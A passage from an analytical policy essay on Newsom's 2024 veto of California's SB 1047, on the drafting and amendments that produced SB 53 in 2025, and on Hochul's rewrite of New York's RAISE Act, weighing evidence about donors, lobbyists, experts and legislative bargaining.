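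The demand for evidence seems the most likely of the four objections to have been sincere, though Newsom could have believed it and still had other reasons to raise it. He had said publicly before the veto that he was trying to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and he returned to that distinction more than once in the veto message. Mowshowitz found only one person, the policy writer Dean Ball, who took any of the message at face value, and Ball vouched only for Newsom's wish to regulate AI in the future.

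### Donors and lobbyists

Critics on the left blamed the tech industry for the veto. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed it to a "tech industry pressure campaign". Among donors, supporters of the bill most often named Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor with early stakes in Google, PayPal and Airbnb.

Conway publicly supported Newsom in 2021, when the governor's opponents forced a recall election, a vote on whether to remove him before the end of his term. Conway gave $200,000 to defeat the recall and convened 75 other industry figures to denounce it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *These tech investors are spending big on either side of California recall* (2021). He also defended Newsom's handling of the pandemic in a statement to Axios for *Silicon Valley leaders push back on governor recall efforts* (2021). Capitol Weekly, which covers California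 politics, later described him as someone Newsom listens to "on all things tech", but said it did not know what effect he had on AI bills.

Conway's lobbying against SB 1047 is less certain. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, said that Conway "reportedly lobbied hard" and had seemingly threatened Wiener's career. Astral Codex Ten said that he "apparently" lobbied against it and guessed that he topped the list of people Newsom owed favors. Neither piece quotes Conway or describes a conversation between him and Newsom. Astral Codex Ten also admitted that it did not fully understand why Conway cared. Transformer reported that he owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but while OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic had come to think it was probably worth having.

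The $200,000 is weak evidence of a bargain. Conway gave it more than two years before Wiener introduced the bill, to a politician whose removal would probably have meant a Republican governor. The former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer gave the same amount, and Reed Hastings of Netflix gave fifteen times as much. The recall did make large gifts unusually valuable, because the normal limits on contributions did not apply. KQED's *Newsom Staved Off the Recall* pointed out that it also brought donations and decisions closer together, since Newsom was still signing that year's bills when the vote took place. But those were the 2021 bills. By September 2024 the gift was three years old, and Newsom had no earlier position on SB 1047 to reverse.

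Andreessen Horowitz, which led the public campaign against the bill, hired Jason Kinney, whom Transformer described as a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, wrote that the firm had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers. Both pieces argued for the bill, but Capitol Weekly (2024) also reported that Kinney was close to Newsom. When it ranked him 36th among the most influential people in California politics that August, it credited the success of his firm, Axiom Advisors, partly to his being "one of the few folks inside Gavin Newsom's inner circle".

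Companies hire people like Kinney to get a hearing, and Andreessen Horowitz probably got one, but that doesn't show what Kinney told Newsom or whether it changed the outcome. Roll Call reported that the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom on X after the veto for "siding with California Dynamism", but he would have welcomed the veto whatever the reason for it. Supporters of the bill had access too. Mark Hamill, J.J. Abrams and the president of the actors' union, Fran Drescher, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it, and employees of leading AI companies told him that its requirements were feasible.

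Newsom vetoed some of the other bills that the technology industry disliked and signed others, which suggests that he did not simply do what technology donors wanted. The table lists some of his 2024 decisions, as reported by Friedland (2024), Consumer Watchdog and the Los Angeles Times.

| Subject of the bill | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of the data used to train generative AI (AB 2013) | Signed |
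| Watermarks on AI-generated content (SB 942) | Signed |
| Disclosure of AI in political advertisements (AB 2355) | Signed |
| Limits on "addictive feeds" for children (SB 976) | Signed |
| A human operator in self-driving trucks | Vetoed |
| Reporting of collisions by autonomous vehicles (AB 3061) | Vetoed |
| A way to opt out of data collection in web browsers | Vetoed |
| Safeguards against catastrophe from frontier models (SB 1047) | Vetoed |

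Newsom signed the bill on addictive feeds over the opposition of trade groups whose members include Meta and Google. In 2022 he signed a children's privacy law, and after NetChoice sued to block it, he complained about the lawsuit directly to technology executives. He signed 17 AI bills in 2024, more than a dozen of them in the 30 days before the veto. Astral Codex Ten argued that he signed less important bills to cover his tracks. That may be true, but the pattern also fits a governor who accepted rules on particular products and content but resisted rules on how companies develop new technology.

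### Pelosi and California's members of Congress

Democrats in Congress publicly lobbied Newsom to veto SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, was the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for AI. On 7 August she told Wiener in a letter that she rarely contacted the legislature about state bills and had not expected this one to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight days later, she and Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa wrote to Newsom. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the letter to Newsom a rare move for members of Congress.

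The eight argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", so the bill relied on standards that did not yet exist. They thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control what users did with their products, and were especially concerned about open-source software. They wrote that the bill would create unnecessary risks for California's economy "with very little public safety benefit". The date of the letter matters because the Assembly Appropriations Committee released its amendments the same day. The amendments weakened the argument about enforcement, but Lofgren and Eshoo still wrote to the Assembly speaker on 19 August.

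Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represented San Francisco, joined the bill's opponents in mid-August. She called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful" in a statement reported in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also wrote an open letter asking for more work on the bill, though she was a longtime ally of Wiener's.

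Politico reported that Pelosi's motive might be electoral, because Wiener was a possible rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied it on the radio on 29 August, saying her position had "nothing to do with elections", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Transformer suggested another motive for some of her colleagues, noting that Google was a major donor to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. We can't learn much about Newsom from either suspicion, because he would have received the same advice from one of the most powerful people in his party even if Pelosi had been acting entirely for her daughter.

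Parts of the veto message resemble what the delegation wrote. Newsom called AI a technology "still in its infancy" and asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". On the day of the veto, Lofgren repeated that any framework should rest on "empirical data", in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). The similar wording suggests that Newsom or his staff had absorbed the delegation's argument, although many other opponents were making it too.

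Newsom openly rejected one of Lofgren's main arguments, that Congress should handle the issue, which was also OpenAI's position. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and that he disagreed with people who saw no role for the state in national security risks. If he was following instructions from Washington, he departed from them on the point that mattered most to the people giving them.

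The delegation had no obvious way to punish Newsom for signing the bill. It probably mattered mainly because it made a veto less politically damaging. Large majorities of Democratic legislators had voted for SB 1047, and a Democratic governor who vetoed it alone would have looked like an industry ally. Because Pelosi, Khanna and the mayor of San Francisco had publicly opposed the bill, Newsom could argue that reasonable Democrats disagreed about it.

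### The state's economy

Newsom made the economic argument in the third paragraph of his message, where he said California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He gave no source for the figure, and it overstates how much of the industry SB 1047 would have affected, because few companies anywhere had trained a model expensive enough for the bill to cover.

The threat that companies would leave was also weaker than it sounded. A law that applied to companies doing business in California would still have applied to a developer that moved its offices to Texas but kept its Californian customers. The state could have lost new investment if founders and investors came to see it as hostile. That effect is difficult to predict, so it was hard for Wiener to disprove opponents' claims about it.

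Newsom had strong reasons to take even a small risk seriously. California faced a large budget deficit that year, and Todd O'Boyle of the trade group Chamber of Progress told the Los Angeles Times that a healthy technology sector was "critical to paying for California's social safety net". Newsom had also intervened for the industry that summer over a bill that would have made Google and Meta pay news publishers. Legislators shelved the bill, and he joined a deal under which Google and the state were to spend $250 million over five years on journalism and AI research.

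Newsom probably did not need much persuading. He entered politics in San Francisco during the technology boom of the 1990s, and Google's founders attended his wedding in 2008. Marc Benioff, the Salesforce executive who interviewed him at Dreamforce, is godfather to his oldest child. In 2013 Newsom published *Citizenville*, which criticizes governments for adopting technology too slowly. Lorena Gonzalez, who led the California Labor Federation, said his favorite word was "innovation".

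The economic explanation has the best support, because Newsom gave it himself, both before the veto and in his veto message. Donors could still have influenced him. Conway and Andreessen Horowitz would have made the same argument about jobs and investment, but Newsom had believed it for twenty years and needed no favor in return for agreeing with them. Nothing in the record from September 2024 shows whether he was protecting the state's economy or friends who owned a large part of it.

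### What the polls found

The best-known poll on SB 1047 found Californians in favor by 62% to 25%. According to Astral Codex Ten, support was strong among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers, and the bill's supporters and opponents had worked out the question together because the wording of an earlier poll from opponents had caused a scandal. The blog parodied the earlier question as asking whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would "DEVASTATE INNOVATION" by creating a giant bureaucracy.

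The wording of such polls matters more than usual because few voters follow a state bill closely, and they learn most of what they know about it from the question. People approve of the bill when the question describes safety tests for dangerous models, but many don't when it describes fines and bureaucrats. A question that both sides accepted is better evidence than one that either side wrote alone. Wiener's office claimed "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in repeated polls, but that claim deserves less weight because it is a sponsor's summary.

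Even if the 62% figure is accurate, it does not show that the veto hurt Newsom politically. People can favor a bill in a survey and then forget about it, while the investors who opposed SB 1047 followed it closely. Newsom also could not run for governor again. Transformer reported that voters said they would hold him personally responsible if an AI catastrophe happened later, but that would hurt him only if one did happen.

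### Ambition and caution

Supporters of the bill suspected that Newsom was thinking about the presidency. Transformer wrote that with "presidential ambitions looming" he had judged it too damaging to alienate rich donors. KQED raised the same possibility more cautiously, describing his ambitions as "presumably on hold". In the last week of September, Newsom did not know whether he could next run in 2028 or would probably have to wait until 2032, because Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee and might win that November.

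Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who co-wrote *The Power of American Governors*, told KQED that a politician of Newsom's stature has to ask, "How will I be judged today, tomorrow, in 5 or 10 years". He said Newsom was hoping to be "on the right side of history". This concern for reputation does little to explain the veto, because ambition could have led Newsom to either decision. A candidate who wanted the industry's money had a reason to veto the bill, while one who expected AI to become dangerous and unpopular had a reason to sign it. Newsom's change of position in 2026 is a better test of Kousser's explanation.

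Kousser also said that many people in Sacramento, himself included, lacked the technical knowledge to predict what SB 1047 would do to the AI industry. He suggested that, with so many companies calling the bill dangerous, Newsom may have decided that "maybe the safer step is just vetoing". Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce fit this explanation. He described watching two experts contradict each other and wondering which was right.

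This kind of caution favors people who want no new law. Opponents only had to convince Newsom that SB 1047 might drive companies out of California. He could have applied the same reasoning to catastrophic risk and concluded that signing was safer. Instead he guarded against the economic danger, which he found easier to picture. His view of the state's economy is therefore an important part of why he vetoed the bill, even if he was sincerely unsure about it.

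### A veto without negotiation

Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature. After the veto, he said he would have welcomed Newsom's objections "when there was time to make changes". By contrast, when Newsom vetoed the bill on self-driving trucks that same weekend, he wrote that he had offered several amendments and that the bill's backers had not accepted them.

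Wiener had to guess how Newsom would respond to the bill. He told KQED in late August that he had made his changes largely to improve its chances with legislators and with Newsom, given the budget deficit. His own statement is better evidence that he acted in anticipation of the governor's reaction than anything in his dealings with Anthropic. The budget explanation fits the removal of the Frontier Model Division better than his other changes, since a new state office would have cost money. Anthropic had asked for the same change, so Newsom's expected view and the company's lobbying both pushed Wiener toward it.

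Wiener misjudged whether Newsom would accept the rest of the bill. He said he was confident that Newsom would give it "a fair shake", and sent him a text that still included audits and a shutdown requirement. This resembles Cameron's account of vetoes, in which legislators misjudge what the executive will accept, except that Newsom made no threat and stated no terms, so Wiener had no bluff to call. Newsom may not have made up his mind by August. He may also have preferred not to name his terms, because a sponsor who met them would have had reason to expect his signature.

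By September the legislature had finished for the year, and Newsom could only sign or veto SB 1047 as it stood. In New York, a governor with the same doubts could have spent the autumn negotiating a chapter amendment and signed a weaker law in December. Newsom could have signed the bill and asked legislators to revise it in 2025, but they had not promised to do so, and the original duties would have remained law if they refused. A veto left existing law unchanged and obliged Wiener to come back to him. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the governor's experts in the next session.

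## SB 53, the bill Newsom signed in 2025

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 drew on the advice of experts Newsom had enlisted on the day of the veto. It requires much less of AI companies than SB 1047 would have. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but they decide what goes in it.

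### The governor's experts

Newsom asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford critic of SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state Supreme Court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group released a draft on 18 March 2025. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), came out on 17 June.

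The report takes no position on any bill, but its discussion of evidence is directly relevant to Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He had complained that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence includes sound predictions as well as harms that have already happened. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. Simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries can all help to justify a rule.

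The group also acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about the danger. Some thought that AI-enabled biological attacks or a loss of human control were decades away, while others thought that society-wide harm could come within months. A government may adopt useless rules if it acts early, or act too late if it waits. The group proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, such as published safety practices, outside testing and incident reports. A legislature can pass these rules before experts agree on how large the risk is.

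The evidence of severe risk had grown since the veto, and the group thought it had grown even between the draft and final versions of its report. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own testing, which is one reason the group wanted outsiders to check it.

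The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The state would rely on developers' knowledge of their own models, and independent parties would check what developers claimed. The report notes that tobacco companies suppressed research on smoking and that energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally, but adds that AI companies might not behave the same way. It calls third-party risk assessment "essential" and recommends legal protection for outside researchers who test models, since companies' terms of service often forbid such work.

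### What Wiener took from the report

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a modest bill to protect whistleblowers and revive CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May. Wiener announced the rules for developers on 9 July, three weeks after the governor's working group released its final report. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, described the new provisions as putting the group's recommendations into law.

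Another co-sponsor, the Secure AI Project, listed four of those recommendations in a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025):

- Developers would publish their safety practices.
- They would also publish the results of tests done before a model's release.
- Developers would have to report serious incidents to the state, and members of the public could do so voluntarily.
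- Whistleblower protection would cover dangerous conduct that broke no existing law.

Wiener's drafters also took sentences from the report for the bill's opening findings, with at least one significant change. Bommasani and colleagues listed whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and the publication of information as three "key instruments" of transparency. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), repeats the sentence but omits outside evaluation. The law also does not include protection for outside researchers.

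The July version left out liability for catastrophic harm from the start. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener ended one of his messages announcing the amendments with "No liability". His SB 1047, which included a duty of reasonable care, had passed both houses a year earlier, so he had little reason to think the legislature would refuse such a duty. Newsom's veto of that bill is the most likely reason he did not try again. Company opposition may have contributed, but it had not stopped SB 1047 in the legislature. This is the clearest case of anticipated reaction in California, because Wiener gave up the provision before any negotiation over the new text and built the rest of the bill on advice that Newsom had commissioned.

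### The summer amendments

The first Assembly committee to consider the expanded bill made it stricter. On 16 July the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added annual independent audits and approved the bill 9 to 0 despite renewed objections from technology companies, Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The audits would have required some outside verification, but only of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, which is narrower than the independent model testing that Bommasani and colleagues described.

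The audits would not have started until 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee also required developers to report imminent threats within 24 hours and to disclose whether they could shut down a model. To spare startups, the committee limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

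The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which on 29 August took up the 261 Senate bills on its suspense file, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 1,200 Bills* (2025), from RCRC, an association of rural counties, calls these hearings "notably opaque". The committee can amend a bill without its author's agreement. New versions of SB 53 followed on 2 and 5 September.

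The table compares the bill after the July hearing with the law. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the 5 September version, lists most of the changes.

| Provision | After the July hearing | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
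| Agency that receives incident reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
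| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Nearly all of these changes favored developers. The narrower definition of an incident may matter most in practice. If a foreign government copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until someone had been hurt. By then, it might be too late for the state to act on the warning.

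The September amendments also added a requirement that smaller frontier developers publish a short report on each new model, which Wiener described as disclosing "basic high level safety details". The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use, but the law does not require it to include a risk assessment.

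### Who asked for the late changes

The legislature's analyses list the changes without naming the people who requested them, so the evidence has to come from dates and from letters.

The audits were probably removed before the final round of talks. The July analysis listed six ways the committee's amendments had strengthened the bill, and the sixth was the audits. An analysis of the 2 September version, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Legislature, 2025), repeats the first five almost word for word, with the revenue threshold updated to $500 million, and omits the sixth. The omission seems deliberate. The document is not fully reliable, because its summary mentions a duty from SB 1047 for computing clusters to check their customers. Still, it suggests that the audits were removed in the Appropriations Committee or in the few days afterward.

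The governor's office took part in the talks that followed, so bargaining over a possible veto took place while the legislature could still change the text. Wiener told members that before the last committee hearing in September he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" on the floor amendments, according to a CalMatters transcript. A year earlier, he had complained that Newsom's office would not engage with him.

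Two of the changes look like the administration's work. They moved duties from the attorney general, who is elected separately, to the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Technology, which both answer to the governor. Moving incident reports to the emergency office also fitted Newsom's 2024 decision to give it a role in AI threats to infrastructure. Developers may have welcomed the transfer to the Department of Technology too, since it meant no official could extend the law to more companies without a new vote of the legislature.

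Industry groups got some of the other changes they wanted. Chamber of Progress had complained that the bill defined catastrophic risk too vaguely and required companies to publish too much detail. The September text narrowed the definition and simplified the disclosures. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet thanked Wiener for reducing the detail required in safety frameworks and transparency reports. They had less success opposing whistleblower rules specific to the AI industry. Wiener removed the protections for contractors but kept them for employees.

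It is not obvious who proposed the higher revenue threshold. All three associations and the governor's experts opposed any threshold based on a company's size. The experts cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built an influential model with relatively modest resources. The higher threshold probably benefited companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, and their investors. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, wrote that the law "was weakened after tech industry lobbying". The sequence of events supports that description, but it does not show whether lobbyists persuaded Wiener, the Appropriations Committee or the governor's staff.

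### SB 53 beside SB 1047

| | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that cost over $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations to train | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
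| Main duties | Write a safety protocol, take reasonable care, release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
| Audits | Every year | None |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down a model | No requirement |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Developers answer for failing to take reasonable care | No new liability |
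| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Penalties | Only after harm or at imminent risk; court orders possible earlier | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |

SB 53 is stricter than its predecessor in one respect. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that publishes no framework, makes materially false statements about it, or fails to follow it, even if nobody has been hurt. But the penalties are small. One violation could cost a company that barely meets the revenue threshold 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the biggest developers a far smaller share.

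The law also lets developers set the standard they have to meet. "They will be defining their own safety protocols," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that added the audits. A developer can rewrite its framework to drop an inconvenient commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This publication requirement may restrain a company that depends on its reputation for safety, but a company that does not mind criticism could lawfully weaken its framework.

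SB 53 contains most of what Anthropic requested in July 2024, including self-written frameworks and the 15-day reporting deadline, and leaves out the audits the company objected to. But it also omits the provision that could have cost developers the most, shared liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had offered to accept in return.

### What the companies wanted in 2025

Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. In a letter quoted by the California Legislature, it praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It argued that, without a law, competition could lead developers to cut back their safety programs as their models became more powerful. Anthropic also wrote that it and many of its rivals already followed the practices the bill required. The law therefore added little burden for such companies and stopped competitors from doing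 less.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the three associations that had thanked Wiener still opposed it unless he made further changes. The associations wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, a more flexible reporting deadline, and clearer limits on responsibility for models that other companies had modified. They thought even a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Wiener did not amend the bill again after 5 September, so the final bill included none of these changes.

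When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it ignored small models, and the bill's supporters insisted that nobody else held that view. The three associations made the same argument in their 2025 letter and said it was consistent with their position on SB 1047. Groups that represent very large companies have an obvious interest in spreading the burden to smaller competitors. Whatever Newsom believed in 2024, he signed a bill in 2025 whose main duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The legislature added a finding that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that new legislation might then be necessary.

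In a letter to Newsom on 12 August, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 contains a much narrower provision, which was not in the July version. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's incident reporting if the federal rule is at least as strict. The provision does not cover safety frameworks or the European code. If it was a response to OpenAI, the company got only a small part of what it asked for.

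### Money, Washington and 2028

Opponents of regulation were also preparing to spend heavily on elections. In late August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future, which began with more than $100 million. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Meta announced its own super PAC for California races. Legislators had more to fear from this money than Newsom did, since he could not run for governor again, but most still voted for SB 53. The bill received 59 votes in the Assembly on 12 September, compared with 48 for SB 1047, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Both totals exceeded the two thirds needed to override a veto.

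Newsom needed money that autumn because he was leading the campaign for Proposition 50, a measure on the 4 November ballot to redraw California's congressional districts in the Democrats' favor. California does not limit contributions to ballot measure campaigns. Companies can also give to charities and public causes at a governor's request, and the governor has to disclose these payments only when they reach $5,000. The fundraising overlapped with his decision on SB 53, much as the 2021 recall campaign had with his decisions on that year's bills.

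The timing gave donors an opportunity, but it is weak evidence of a bargain. After 5 September Newsom could only sign or veto the bill as written, and he signed it against the wishes of most of the industry's associations. Any influence donors bought would have to be in the earlier amendments. The strongest evidence of a bargain would be a contributor who gave to one of his causes in August and got specific wording in the next version of the bill.

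Pressure from Washington mostly helped the bill. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, and Wiener announced his expanded bill eight days later. He may have been waiting for the experts' final report rather than for the Senate, but after the vote his bill was no longer likely to be void within months. Congress could still override state laws later. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, thought that SB 53 could become a template for other states if Congress did not do so first.

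Newsom, a likely candidate for president in 2028, had good reasons to sign a bill like this one. He could tell Democratic voters that he had acted on AI while Republicans in Washington did nothing, and he could tell technology donors that he had turned a harsh bill into a mild one. His ambition was also consistent with his veto in 2024. It helps explain why he preferred a light bill to a strict one or none, but he would have had similar reasons as the governor of a state that depends on the industry.

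### What Newsom said when he signed

Newsom presented the law as a balance, saying in his office's 2025 announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, that California had shown it could protect communities "while also ensuring that the growing AI industry continues to thrive". In his signing message, he argued that California had a role in shaping "well-balanced AI policies" elsewhere, particularly while there was no comprehensive federal law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York later used SB 53 as a template for its own law.

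The announcement repeated the veto message's count of leading AI companies in California and added that Bay Area companies had received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI startups in 2024. Newsom had cited the industry's size to explain his 2024 veto, and his office now cited it to praise SB 53. California's economic stake had not shrunk, so it cannot by itself explain why his decision changed, though it explains more about the kind of law he was willing to sign.

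In a joint statement welcoming SB 53, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said the law "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report. They did not claim that it put those principles fully into practice. Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the experts and for "working with us to refine the legislation", which further confirms that the governor's office helped to shape the text.

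### Persuaded by evidence, or offered less?

Newsom may have meant what he wrote in his veto message. He asked for evidence, his experts supplied it, and he signed a bill based on their report. He had also made it harder for himself to veto that bill, because he would have needed a new objection, and few people would have believed it. He went further in September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

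The other reading is that SB 53 became acceptable because Wiener and his colleagues had removed most of what companies disliked. The best test of the two readings is how the law treats the points on which the experts and the industry disagreed. The experts wanted developers to disclose more, and the associations called much of that disclosure impractical. The law requires it, but with less detail and more confidentiality than the July version. The experts also considered outside verification essential, but the law doesn't require any. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, but it could comply by truthfully reporting that it hardly uses them.

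The second reading therefore better explains the content of SB 53, while the experts' report better explains why Newsom signed a frontier AI law at all. The report gave him a respectable reason to act after the veto and gave Wiener a text to quote back to him, but it did not protect the recommendation that companies would have found most intrusive.

It is harder to say how much of this was Newsom's doing. The veto is almost certainly why SB 53 has no liability for catastrophic harm, since Wiener did not even propose it. Legislators did add the audits, however, knowing that Newsom would have to approve the bill, and the Appropriations Committee seems to have removed them before the floor amendments that Wiener negotiated with the administration. Newsom's staff may have asked for the cut privately, or the committee may have made it for the companies or to avoid a second veto. The audits would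 have begun three years after Newsom left office, so they would have done little harm to the industry while he was governor, and he may have been willing to sign a bill that included them.

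## Hochul's rewrite of New York's RAISE Act

Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to replace nearly all of its text. The legislature had passed the bill in June and Hochul negotiated in December, so comparing the two texts shows fairly directly what she changed. In California, Governor Newsom's changes to SB 53 are hard to separate from the legislature's own, because Scott Wiener negotiated the bill with Newsom's staff before the final votes.

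### What the legislature passed

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both New York City Democrats, sponsored the bill. On 12 June 2025 the Senate passed it 58 to 1 and the Assembly passed it 119 to 22. Overriding a veto takes 42 of the 63 senators and 100 of the 150 Assembly members, so the bill had 16 votes to spare in the Senate and 19 in the Assembly. Democrats held only 41 Senate seats, so at least 17 Republicans voted for it. Two of them, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, were among its 17 Senate sponsors, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). These majorities gave the sponsors less protection against a veto than they appeared to, because the legislature had not overridden a governor since 2006.

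The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A cheaper model also counted if its developer had spent over $5 million making it by knowledge distillation, which uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

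Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version, put appropriate safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model committing a crime with no meaningful human involvement.

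The bill's definition of deployment included a company's own use of its model, except for training and testing. A developer could therefore have broken the law by using a dangerous model internally, even if no customer had access. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million in penalties for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to order a developer to stop.

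By then the legislature had dropped the bill's independent audits. The 3 June version required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. It also barred retaliation against employees and contractors who reported serious risks, and let courts hold affiliated companies responsible if they had arranged their structure to escape liability. The 10 June version, which both houses passed two days later, had none of these provisions. It also made it harder to attribute a criminal's actions to a developer. The earlier text required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely, while the later text also required the harm to be foreseeable and preventable.

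These provisions were already out of the bill by December, so Hochul did not negotiate their removal then. The dates do not show whether legislators removed them for the companies, for hesitant colleagues or in anticipation of her reaction.

### An offer to replace the whole bill

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul six months later, on 9 December, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. According to other accounts, her ten days to act on it began on 8 December. Reporters variously gave her deadline as 19, 20 or 31 December.

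On 9 December Hochul sent legislators a "redline", a marked-up copy of the bill. She had crossed out the entire text and replaced it with language almost word for word from SB 53, which Newsom had signed ten weeks earlier. We can be fairly confident about this because City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) drew partly on a copy of the draft. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) gave the same account from unnamed people who had read it, as did Issie Lapowsky in Transformer and David Dayen in the American Prospect.

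Hochul's draft applied the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, regardless of how much they had spent on training. It did not ban the release of dangerous models. A company would have had to publish the results of its safety tests, but as Lapowsky pointed out, it could still have released a model that failed them. Developers would have had 15 days to report most incidents instead of 72 hours, and the maximum fine would have been $1 million.

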